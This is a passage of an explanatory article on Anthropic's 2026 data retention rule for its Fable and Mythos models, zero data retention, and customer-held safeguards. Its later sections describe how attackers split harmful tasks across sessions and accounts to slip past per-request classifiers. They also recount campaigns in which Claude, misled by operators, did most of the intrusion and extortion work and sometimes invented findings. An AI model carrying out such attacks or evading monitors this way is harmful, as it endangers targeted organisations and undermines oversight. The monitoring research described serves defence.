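# Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for enterprise customers and its partial reversal

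## Zero data retention and what changed between June and November 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two new Claude models and required every business using them to accept 30-day storage of its inputs and the models' outputs. The requirement applied even to companies for which Anthropic had agreed to store nothing. On September 1, Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the generally available models with no data storage. EFS entered public beta on November 23.

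The 30-day rule remains the default. In early December Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a reference page for developers, still listed 30-day retention as a requirement for the company's most capable models. A customer with neither the temporary exemption nor EFS must accept 30-day retention or use a different Claude model. The CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change, and *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) is more accurate.

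### What a provider receives and what it keeps

A prompt is everything a customer sends to a model in one request. It can be a typed question, but businesses often attach material to an instruction, such as a contract to summarize or a few thousand lines of source code to correct. The output is the model's reply. Anthropic also calls the prompt the "input" and the output the "response" or "completion".

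Companies often have their own software send prompts through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can make of another over a network. A law firm's document system might send each incoming contract to Claude through the API and file the summary it gets back, without a lawyer opening a chat window. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can also use the API, and a single task may take many requests that contain pieces of a company's code.

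Under any arrangement, the computers running the model must hold the text in memory while they process it. Retention means keeping a copy in storage, or "at rest", after the answer has been sent. The contract sets how long the copy is kept, who can open it and whose storage it is in.

Retaining data is separate from training on it, and a provider can keep a customer's records for years without ever training on them. Training a model on a text adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting or producing similar text, and traces of the text can then surface in answers to other people. By default, Anthropic trains on business customers' inputs and outputs only if they choose to allow it, for instance by sending in feedback or a bug report, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* The June rule did not change this default. When it launched the models,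 Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the retained data or to use it for any purpose unrelated to safety. The promise allows safety uses, and Anthropic named one of them, finding and reducing false alarms from its misuse detectors. Under the stricter terms of EFS, the stored conversations will not be used to train either models or the detectors, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

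The dispute that followed was about storage. A promise not to train on its data does little for a customer worried about storage, because an intruder can still steal a stored copy and a court can still order its disclosure.

### Zero data retention

Zero data retention (ZDR) is an agreement that the provider will not store a customer's prompts and outputs once it has returned the response. Anthropic sells such agreements, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a nearly identical promise to eligible API customers that OpenAI will keep neither prompts nor responses after it has processed a request.

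Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. Anthropic may still keep content where the law requires it or where it needs the content to combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated systems that check traffic for signs of harm. If a classifier flags a session as possible misuse, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under ZDR. ZDR was therefore not an absolute guarantee even before June. Under the agreement, Anthropic gave up keeping traffic that nothing had flagged. It could check each request as it passed, but it could not go back a week later and look at several hundred innocent-looking requests together. Anthropic justifies the June rule by arguing that some attacks can be detected only through this kind of later review.

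ZDR also covers only some of Anthropic's products. It applies to the API and to Claude Code when a company runs it with an API key. A separate version covers Claude Code on Claude Enterprise, for accounts that Anthropic has qualified. ZDR does not cover Claude for Excel or the ordinary chat interface on the Team and Enterprise plans, so a company can have a ZDR agreement for its software while Anthropic stores its employees' chats. Some API functions also need to store data. Batch processing, where a customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later, keeps data for 29 days, and the containers in which Claude runs code can keep it for up to 30. Under the original form of ZDR, Anthropic generally does not block customers from using these functions, but the agreement does not cover the data involved, and it is up to the customer's engineers to know that.

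A company must apply for ZDR through Anthropic's sales staff, and Anthropic decides whether to grant it. Each approval covers one organization, so a group with several accounts needs an approval for each.

The companies that arrange zero data retention mostly handle other people's confidential information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says that retained data is most difficult for regulated industries, many of which have rules about who may see certain information. Its three examples are privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Privileged legal material is confidential communication between lawyers and clients, which a court normally cannot demand, though disclosing it to outsiders can put that protection at risk. Non-public information includes a bank's knowledge of a merger before it is announced. Drug-safety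 reports describe harm to patients. Almost any large firm also has an administrative reason to prefer zero retention. When a new supplier starts holding its sensitive data, the firm may have to notify all its customers and amend its contracts with them, and it has to meet its internal rules on storage and auditing. It avoids much of this work if the supplier stores nothing.

Anthropic offers a separate health-data agreement to organizations that handle records protected by HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Under this agreement, Anthropic may retain data but must encrypt it, restrict access and log who opens it. Anthropic tells these customers that they do not need ZDR as well, but some uses require both. For example, the agreement covers Claude Code run with a key from Anthropic's developer console only if the organization has ZDR switched on.

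"Zero data retention" (ZDR) has had two meanings since EFS launched. Anthropic now calls the original arrangement "Legacy ZDR" and the new one "EFS ZDR". Under Legacy ZDR, no copy exists after the response, apart from the exceptions above. Under EFS ZDR, a copy exists in the customer's own storage, and "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. A few days before the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) distinguished where a compulsory copy is kept from whether one exists at all. EFS gives customers most of what they wanted if they were worried about an outside company holding their data, but not if they wanted no record anywhere.

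### The ordinary terms, and why most customers saw no change

Most of the argument about the June rule makes sense only in light of the terms Anthropic's other business customers already had. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* commits the company to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them. The exceptions are services where the customer controls a longer retention period, separate agreements such as zero data retention, enforcement of Anthropic's usage policy, and legal obligations. If the classifiers flag a chat as a violation, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. In products with a chat history, conversations stay until the user deletes them, and Anthropic then has 30 days to clear them from its back-end systems.

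Anthropic already stored ordinary API customers' data for up to 30 days on any Claude model, and the new rule required 30 days. It also already retained data from subscribers to its consumer plans. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* therefore limits the change to organizations with ZDR, whether they buy from Anthropic or through a cloud company, and everyone else has nothing to configure.

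Anthropic's ordinary terms call for deletion within 30 days, whereas its *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for the models under the rule. On paper, a customer on ordinary terms lost the chance of earlier deletion, but the loss is small because those terms do not promise it.

Anthropic had previously stored no copy of ZDR customers' traffic, but it now kept a complete copy of whatever they sent to the new models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, published the day after the launch, warned that using one of the new models voided a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. The agreement still covered traffic to older Claude models, but ZDR customers could no longer use Anthropic's best model without having their data retained.

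### Mythos, Fable and the routes to them

Mythos is Anthropic's name for its highest capability tier. In April 2026, Anthropic released the first model in the tier, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software through a program called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recounts that Anthropic at first considered the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient. A public version followed in less than three months.

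On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted in some areas, and only approved partners can use it. Claude Fable 5 is the version for everyone else. When classifiers detect that a request to Fable 5 concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or appears to be an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing system, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. It has continued to release the models in pairs, with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at the end of August and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

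All six are "Covered Models", Anthropic's term for models capable enough to need extra safeguards, including 30-day retention by default. The dispute has mostly been about Fable, because it is the one any business can buy. The interim exemption, which lets eligible customers use ZDR until they move to EFS, applies to the Fable models but not to Mythos.

Companies can buy access to these models directly from Anthropic, through its Claude Platform, or through one of the three large cloud companies, where many customers already keep their data and have contracts. Amazon sells Claude both as Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs, and as part of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's own service for AI models. Google offers it through its Agent Platform and Microsoft through Microsoft Foundry.

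The June rule covered all of these routes, so a company could not avoid it by changing supplier. Anthropic handles the retained data for direct customers and for Claude Platform on AWS. On Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, the data stays within the cloud company's environment, but Bedrock customers still lost their zero-retention terms. The route also affects who can now avoid the rule. When the beta opened, according to Pogorelec, EFS was available through Anthropic, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft Foundry to follow.

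### Dates

All of these fall in 2026.

- June 9: Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and begins requiring 30-day retention for both.
- June 10: Forrester warns businesses that the rule overrides existing zero-retention agreements.
- August 19: OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing, a way to look for misuse across many requests under ZDR.
- August 20: Reuters reports that Anthropic plans to let enterprise customers hold the retained data in their own cloud, as Popular AI relates.
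- September 1: Anthropic announces EFS and the interim exemption for eligible customers.
- November 23: Anthropic opens EFS in public beta, and Bonifacic reports that enterprise customers can now keep the records themselves.

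## The June rule: 30 days of retention for the most capable models

Anthropic set out the rule on its help site on June 9, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* said the company would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days "for trust and safety purposes" on every platform that offered the models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported that the requirement covered all traffic, so Anthropic would store whole conversations even if nothing in them looked suspicious. Anthropic wanted to find attacks that show up only across many requests.

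The change affected three groups of ZDR customers. Some had ZDR on a workspace, a division of a company's Claude account with its own API keys and settings. Others used Claude Code with ZDR under Claude Enterprise. The rest had ZDR through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic made no exception for the vetted partners using Mythos 5.

The rule had been in force for three days when both models went offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on July 1, with the rule unchanged. The same day, the lawyer Lutkus repeated his warning to regulated industries in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read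 This* (2026).

### Which models are covered

Anthropic decides which models count as Covered Models. It defines them as Claude models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. Its examples are software engineering, scientific reasoning, cybersecurity and agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a long series of steps by itself. Anthropic refers to "capability thresholds", but its definition contains no test score, so customers cannot tell in advance whether the next Claude model will be covered.

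So far Anthropic has designated three pairs of models:

- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026
- Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on August 31, 2026
- Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9, 2026

No model outside the Mythos tier is on the list.

Anthropic's pages differ slightly on the retention period. The help page gives 30 days, while the list of Covered Models gives "at least 30 days", followed by automatic deletion. Amazon gives "up to 30 days" for Bedrock. A customer that has promised its own clients deletion by a fixed date would need to settle this in its contract, because "at least" sets no deadline.

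### What Anthropic promised about the stored data

In June, Anthropic said its employees could open a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. Automated systems, however, scanned all the retained data for harmful content.

Only a small set of approved reviewers could open flagged conversations, and their software blocked exporting, copying and downloading. This made it harder for a reviewer to take a customer's files, though the reviewer could still read what was on the screen.

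Anthropic also promised to record every access in a log that reviewers could not suppress or change. The log would not stop anyone from opening a conversation, but Anthropic could use it to find out afterward who had. At launch, Anthropic described the logging as a protection it had "instituted", and Lutkus asked whether the company had tracked such access before. The word suggests that the logging was new, but it does not prove that earlier access went unrecorded.

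Anthropic would automatically delete the data after 30 days, with some exceptions. Eligible organizations could also add "access transparency" audit logs and a customer-managed encryption key, which they could withdraw to make the stored data unreadable. Anthropic did not offer these controls to every customer under the rule, so some had to rely on Anthropic's own record of who had opened their data.

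Anthropic's launch-day promise not to train new Claude models on the retained data applied as well.

Anthropic referred customers to a technical white paper in its online Trust Center, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Data Retention and Review*. Anthropic said the paper covers how someone might access or misuse retained data, and the matching privacy controls. Forrester reported that the paper also explains when Anthropic keeps data longer than 30 days.

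The controls described on the help page mostly address misuse by Anthropic's staff. The access limits and the log guard against employees reading conversations without cause, and the export block guards against reviewers taking copies. For outside attackers, the page gives only a general description of Anthropic's security program. Deletion after 30 days limits how much an intruder could steal at any one time.

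### The exceptions, and what ZDR already allowed

The June page allowed Anthropic to keep data longer than 30 days if the data was part of a safety investigation or if the law required it. Anthropic's general terms also let it keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* reported in June that this period applied to the new models too.

ZDR customers had already accepted most of this, because their agreements had the same exceptions for legal duties and flagged sessions. The June rule added 30-day storage of everything else.

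That storage made the old exceptions matter more. Under ZDR, a conversation that passed the automated check was gone once Claude had answered. Under the 30-day rule, the same conversation could pass at first but be flagged a week later by cross-request monitoring, which checks many stored requests together. Anthropic could then keep it for up to two years. Similarly, if a court ordered Anthropic to hand over a customer's data under ZDR, it would have only flagged material and whatever the law already required it to keep. Under the rule, it could also have a month of the customer's ordinary work.

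Forrester raised a related worry about the government. It pointed out that the 30-day window coincided with a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release, and wrote that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now adjacent. This is weak evidence of a connection, because the framework Forrester described concerns early access to models, and nothing in Anthropic's rule gives officials access to customers' conversations. There is better reason to worry that the government could obtain stored data through an ordinary, valid legal demand.

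### What a customer had to do

ZDR customers that changed nothing kept their old terms but could not use the new models. If they sent a request to Fable 5, the API returned an error message that "your organization or workspace must have data retention enabled." In Claude Code, according to Lutkus, the model was either missing from the menu or disabled with a notice. A setting that normally picks the best available model used Opus instead.

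To get access through Anthropic's own platform, the customer had to turn on retention for at least one workspace. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* gives the current steps. An administrator or owner opens the data retention page, picks a workspace, selects "Standard data retention (30-day retention)" and saves. The default workspace always follows the organization's overall setting, so a company with only a default workspace must create another.

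A dialog box then asks the administrator to accept Section F of Anthropic's Service Specific Terms, which supplements the organization's existing agreement. Retention starts only after the administrator accepts. An administrator can therefore change the terms for a workspace in a few clicks, even if the company's lawyers spent months negotiating its ZDR agreement.

The change usually takes effect immediately and applies only to later requests. ZDR continues in the company's other workspaces but stops for everything in this one, apparently including requests to older Claude models. A company that wants to limit what Anthropic stores therefore has good reason to use a separate workspace just for Fable.

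An administrator can later return a workspace to zero data retention, unless the workspace uses customer-managed encryption keys.

Other routes had their own settings:

| Route | Where the customer turned on retention | Where the records would be, according to Anthropic in June |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform | Each workspace | With Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Each workspace | With Anthropic |
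| Amazon Bedrock | The customer's AWS account or a project within it | In the customer's AWS environment |
| Google's Agent Platform | The customer's Google Cloud environment | In the customer's Google Cloud environment |
| Microsoft Foundry | A separate Azure subscription, if the existing one had ZDR | Anthropic gave no location |

For Foundry, Anthropic now describes itself as the data processor, meaning that it handles the data on the customer's behalf. Companies using Claude Code with ZDR under Claude Enterprise could have the account's primary owner change the setting, or ask Anthropic to help set up a separate test organization.

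### Did Bedrock data leave Amazon?

Anthropic and Amazon gave Bedrock customers contradictory accounts of where their data would go. Anthropic said on June 9 that the data would stay in the customer's AWS environment. The same day, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced Fable 5 and warned customers who turned on retention that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary."

InfoQ (2026) reported that with every earlier Claude model on Bedrock, prompts and outputs had stayed inside AWS and Anthropic never saw them. That guarantee was part of Bedrock's appeal and had helped it pass customers' legal and security reviews.

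Bedrock's settings supported Amazon's account. The mid-June version of AWS's *Data retention* listed several modes that customers could choose from. With `none`, AWS stored nothing. With `default`, AWS might store data but did not share it with the model's developer. With `provider_data_share`, the customer allowed AWS to store data and share it with the developer. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required `provider_data_share`, and AWS wrote that it shared their prompts and outputs with Anthropic.

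The warning seems deliberate, because AWS left the sentence about the boundary in place when it revised the launch post on June 9 and June 10 to correct sample code and add instructions for the retention setting. In Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock*, a developer still used the sharing mode to reach the model on July 5.

By September 1, AWS had a different arrangement. When it introduced Fable 5.1, it required a new mode called `aws_review`, under which AWS keeps the data for up to 30 days inside its own boundary and Amazon's staff do any human review. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, that review is for traffic that classifiers have flagged. The November version of AWS's *Data retention* labels the sharing mode "legacy" and adds that Bedrock does not share content with model providers "today", even for customers who still have that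 mode on.

Amazon's account of the June terms is more credible because AWS ran the service and required customers to authorize the sharing. But that authorization does not prove that Anthropic received any of their conversations. The later assurance was about "today" and does not settle what happened between June and August.

Even when a customer allowed sharing for an account, AWS did not pass the account's Opus 4.8 requests to Anthropic, so Bedrock's setting was narrower in that respect than Anthropic's workspace switch. If Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request and Opus 4.8 answered instead, AWS did not share the Opus answer either. AWS also let a company's central administrators prevent staff from choosing any mode except `none`.

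Bedrock customers also had a possible way around the rule. In its mid-June documentation, AWS told customers who needed ZDR for compliance to contact their AWS account manager, and said it would consider each account together with the model's maker. Forrester's June 10 statement that there was no opt-out accurately described the general rule, but within days AWS was at least inviting requests for exceptions.

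### How the wording has changed

Anthropic began editing the help page, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, almost immediately. A copy from the page's first hours includes endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Anthropic had removed both endorsements by June 10. Later edits changed the privacy promises.

| Subject | June 10 | December |
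|---|---|---|
| When staff can read conversations | After a flag for potential serious harm, or at the customer's written request | Only through a "controlled access path", for example after a flag for potential harm |
| Reviewers' software | Blocks exporting, copying and downloading | No mention |
| Reasons to keep data past 30 days | A safety investigation or a legal duty | An automated flag or a legal duty |
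| White paper | Linked | No link |

The current wording on staff access is looser. In June, Anthropic gave two circumstances in which an employee could read a conversation and ruled out all others. It now gives one circumstance as an example, so others may also qualify, and the harm no longer has to be "serious". The data protection passage now begins by stating plainly that no Anthropic personnel can read retained conversations by default, but the June text had the same effect.

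Anthropic may still block reviewers from exporting data, since it could have removed the sentence from its help page without changing the software. But customers can no longer cite the page as a public promise, so those who care about the block would need it in their contracts.

The new reason for keeping data past 30 days appears broader. An investigation suggests that someone decided to look closer at a case, whereas software can flag content by itself, even by mistake. But Anthropic already allowed itself to keep flagged content for up to two years, so the new text may just describe the existing practice more accurately. Its list of Covered Models still uses the older phrase, "safety investigation", so the two current pages don't match.

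Most of these edits came well before the September announcement. A copy of the page from July 26 shows that Anthropic had already changed the passages on staff access and deletion and removed the export block, but the page still linked to the white paper. By December, Anthropic had removed that link and added a notice that some customers could use Fable with ZDR.

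## The attacks that retained records are meant to reveal

Anthropic introduced the June rule because, it argued, classifiers that check each request on its own miss attacks whose separate pieces look harmless. OpenAI agrees that detecting some risks requires context over time, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

### How a divided attack gets past per-request screening

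Suppose someone wants to break into a company and steal its customer records. They might list the company's computers, check which passwords work and sort through a large database. Security staff and engineers do all of this for legitimate reasons, often with Claude's help. If each task reaches Claude in a separate session, a classifier that checks one session at a time finds only ordinary technical work.

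Splitting an attack across messages in one conversation hides it less than splitting it across sessions or accounts. Software that uses the API normally sends the earlier messages along with each new one, so a classifier can read them together. A new session or account starts without those messages.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much splitting a harmful task across sessions helps an attacker. They gave nine AI models the same tasks in three forms, in 1,080 runs, and counted a run as a success if the attacker got at least half of what the task required. The success rate was 18.7% when the whole task came in one message, 26% when it was spread over one conversation and 37.4% when each piece went to a fresh session. Two of the nine models showed no meaningful increase.

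They then compared three ways of detecting such attacks on 336 test scenarios. A detector that judged each session separately found 44.6% of the attacks. One that kept each user's 20 most suspicious messages and judged them together found 72%. Their own design, which kept a checklist of the harmful components each user had obtained so far, found 75%.

These results support Anthropic's main claim, but they also show that a detector can work across sessions without storing whole conversations. In September, Anthropic argued that analyzing each interaction separately and then immediately discarding the data is not enough. That is true if the provider keeps nothing, but the checklist detector reads each session separately and afterward needs only the checklist, so it could discard the text.

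A detector that uses a checklist cannot recognize an attack that nobody has listed, because experts must work out the components of each attack in advance. A provider with the full text can search it again when it learns of a new kind of attack.

If the classifier results that Anthropic keeps under ZDR include mildly suspicious scores as well as flags, Anthropic could add up the results for each account without storing any conversations.

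Isak and Dressman tracked single user accounts, but an attacker can open several. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a test attack that spread its work over many accounts. An ordinary monitor caught it only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. Their own monitor groups similar requests from different accounts, keeps the most suspicious ones, and has a language model read a group once enough evidence has built up.

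They tested it on simulated traffic with 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. When both monitors were set to catch 85% of the attacks, the new one wrongly refused 4.3% of benign conversations and the ordinary one refused 9%. The advantage shrank as the benign traffic grew. Brown and colleagues wrote that their method "helps to catch but does not solve" the problem. Neither study tested Anthropic's detectors.

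### How weak evidence adds up

A hypothetical example shows why records of earlier requests matter. Suppose one account in 10,000 is hostile, and a hostile account is twice as likely as an innocent one to send a certain kind of suspicious request. Before any requests arrive, the odds that an account is hostile are 1 to 9,999. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each suspicious request doubles those odds.

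| Independent suspicious requests | Odds that the account is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 to 5,000 |
| 10 | About 1 to 10 |
| 14 | About 1.6 to 1 |
| 20 | About 105 to 1 |

Screening each request separately without storing the results restarts the calculation each time, so it never gets past the first row. Blocking accounts on that evidence would block about 5,000 innocent customers for each hostile one. Twenty doublings multiply the starting odds by about a million, which is enough to make a very rare explanation likely.

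The doubling assumes that the requests are independent evidence, but real requests often aren't. Suppose a bank hires a specialist to test its defenses for an afternoon, and the specialist sends Claude 20 suspicious requests. The first gives the provider some evidence, but the other 19 add very little because they come from the same innocent job. If the 20 requests provide only as much evidence as four independent ones, the odds are about 1 to 625, and a system that treated them all as independent would be badly wrong about the bank.

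Stored conversations may show whether 20 scores came from one afternoon of authorized testing or from 20 unrelated incidents. The scores alone look the same in both cases, which is a reason to store the text as well.

The example also leaves out every request that looked innocent. A large company might send hundreds of thousands of requests in a month, and 20 of them could look suspicious by chance. A real detector has to measure what share of an account's traffic is suspicious.

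### Why false alarms need reviewers

Suppose the provider in the example has a million accounts, 100 of them hostile, and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones, or about 1,000 accounts. Even if the detector also catches all 100 hostile accounts, only about one flag in 11 is correct.

If the provider suspended every flagged account automatically, it would cut off 1,000 innocent customers to stop 100 hostile ones. Some of the innocent customers might be hospitals or banks that had built Claude into their daily work. Someone therefore has to review the flags before the provider acts, and that person needs records to read. Anthropic likewise says the purpose of human review is to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms.

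The example's 0.1% false alarm rate may be too low. Brown and colleagues' monitor had a rate many times higher when it caught 85% of attacks, although they counted conversations and the example counts accounts. About 96% of the sessions that Isak and Dressman's detector flagged were attacks, but they had deliberately balanced attacks and harmless activity in their test. That share would be far lower in real traffic, where attacks are rare.

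Anthropic's staff did this reviewing under the June rule, but under EFS it is the customer's job. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to staff the alert queue itself.

### The campaigns Anthropic points to

Anthropic's help page for the June rule lists state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that shows up only across many requests. It also mentions jailbreaking by repetition, in which someone sends many versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Anthropic had disclosed a major extortion campaign and a major espionage campaign in 2025. In November 2026, Pogorelec cited a third operation, from Anthropic's September threat report, to explain the need for EFS.

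#### Data extortion, August 2025

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a criminal used Claude Code in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations in about a month. The targets included health-care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) reported the case on August 28, the week Anthropic disclosed it.

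Claude searched for weak points, collected login details, helped the criminal get into networks and organized the stolen data. It then analyzed the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

Anthropic does not say how it first noticed the campaign. Afterward it banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity, along with a second detection method. Developing new tools suggests its existing checks were not good enough, but it doesn't show that they failed for lack of stored data.

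The case supports the June rule less than it first appears to, because a request to write a ransom note looks suspicious even on its own. A better per-request classifier might have caught it without storing anything.

#### Espionage, November 2025

Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign on November 13, 2025 (Fortune, 2025). *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

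Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. It explored the targets' systems, found weaknesses and used them to get in, then collected login details and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Human operators chose the targets and approved the major steps. They also had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated some findings and occasionally made them up.

The operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work and divided it into tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation." Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually exposed it. Anthropic then spent ten days determining the operation's extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organizations.

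This case supports cross-request monitoring better than the other two. The pattern over time exposed the group, whose individual tasks looked legitimate. The ten-day investigation would also have been much harder if Anthropic had kept no earlier sessions.

The first detection may not have required stored text. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second, which a provider can notice by counting requests. Brown and colleagues describe Anthropic as piecing together evidence from separate sessions. That fits the investigation, but Anthropic does not explain in its report what led to the first detection.

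#### The operation against about 50 organizations, September 2026

Anthropic published its next major threat report on September 10, 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes, among others, an operation that targeted about 50 organizations in fields such as education, energy, health care and finance, as well as several governments. Anthropic traced the operation to Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates.

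The operators stole students' personal data from an education-technology company, gained access to a retailer's live systems and took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A lead AI agent divided the work among other agents running in parallel. The operators also used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products, and part of the operation kept running while they were away.

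The attackers saved their target lists and stolen login details between sessions, so that each session could continue from the last. Anthropic worries that an attacker can keep a record of the whole campaign while a provider under zero data retention (ZDR) keeps almost nothing from one request to the next.

Anthropic says it identified and investigated the group, banned its accounts and added monitoring for related activity. It does not say how it found the group.

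### Stolen credentials

Monitoring ZDR customers can seem odd, because Anthropic approves each one and many are regulated businesses with little reason to attack anyone.

But Anthropic can't be sure that a request from a customer's account comes from the customer. Software identifies itself to the API with a key, a secret string of characters that it sends with every request. Anyone who steals the key can send requests in the customer's name. In September, Anthropic said some of the recent misuse it had seen involved stolen enterprise credentials.

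The September threat report contains several examples. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. In a separate case, a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media outlets and think tanks using only stolen keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

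Anthropic says a thief can resell stolen keys, use computing that the victim pays for, and make the activity appear to come from the victim. The ShinyHunters affiliates took their keys from customers' systems, and Anthropic says they did not compromise its own systems.

If someone stole a ZDR customer's key, that customer's privacy terms would cover the thief's requests. This could make ZDR keys especially attractive to attackers, although Anthropic has not reported anyone seeking them out for this reason.

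A provider needs to know what an account normally does to recognize a thief using it. Suppose a law firm's software summarizes contracts during office hours, and one night the same key starts sending questions about another company's network. The provider can easily spot the change by comparing it with the previous few weeks of traffic, but might miss it without those records. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes this kind of check, which compares spikes in activity with an account's typical usage.

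A provider could make part of that comparison without the prompts, by recording when requests arrive, how many there are and which network they come from. But it would need the text, or at least a summary, to notice that the subject had changed from contracts to computer networks. In August 2025, Anthropic was already summarizing individual interactions and analyzing the summaries together to find misuse that is visible only in aggregate.

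Credential theft is the best reason to extend monitoring to ZDR customers, because it applies even if all of them are honest. They also have an interest in catching the thief, who is spending their money and making them look responsible for an attack.

### Did detection depend on ZDR customers' data, or on 30 days of it?

Anthropic does not say whether the accounts in the three campaigns had ZDR. They probably did not, because a spy or an extortionist has good reason to avoid the attention that applying for it brings. Anthropic also describes the operators' work in detail, so it evidently had records of some of it, but it may keep flagged sessions even under ZDR. The stolen keys could have belonged to ZDR customers, but Anthropic has not said so.

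The June rule did not help catch any of the three campaigns. Anthropic had disclosed two of them months before the rule began. The September report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, which overlaps with the rule. But the attackers in its cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule does not cover. The only misuse of a Fable or Mythos-class model in the report was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities.

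The campaigns therefore show that Anthropic can find serious attacks under its older terms. It is reasonable to infer from them that ZDR traffic poses a danger, since the same campaigns run through a ZDR account would have left Anthropic with much less to investigate. But Anthropic has not published an example of an attack that it missed, or found late, because the customer had ZDR.

The lack of reported cyberattacks using Fable is also hard to interpret. Anthropic says the safeguards on its Fable and Mythos models greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, which may be why none were reported. The models had also been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and they were offline for part of June. Anthropic may also have missed some attacks.

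There is even less evidence for 30 days in particular. Anthropic's help page says that detection requires keeping data "temporarily," and its September announcement refers to "a meaningful period of time." Neither explains why the period should be 30 days. The published cases suggest that weeks of records are more useful than hours. The extortionist hit 17 organizations in about a month, and the stolen keys stayed in use for three weeks in one case and a month in another. But these cases don't show that a detector with two weeks of records would have failed.

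The right retention period is hard to guess because it depends on how quickly attackers work, as the invented example shows. If a hostile account sends one independent suspicious request every two days, a 30-day record contains 15 of them, and the odds that the account is hostile, based on that record, are about 3 to 1. A seven-day record contains only three or four, and the odds are still worse than 1 to 600. If the account sends 20 in one day, a single day's record is enough. Anthropic has much better information than outsiders do about how quickly real attackers work.

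Anthropic may have chosen 30 days because its ordinary API terms already used that figure, so it would have had the systems to store and delete data on that schedule. Anthropic has not given this as its reason.

Anthropic also has not published how many attacks its cross-request monitoring finds that per-request screening misses, or how often each method raises a false alarm. Without those figures, customers cannot judge how much safety they get in return for the stored data. Anthropic could measure part of this from the ordinary customers' traffic it already stores. It could run its detectors on the last 7, 14 and 30 days of records and count how many confirmed attacks each run misses.

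## The customers who objected, and why

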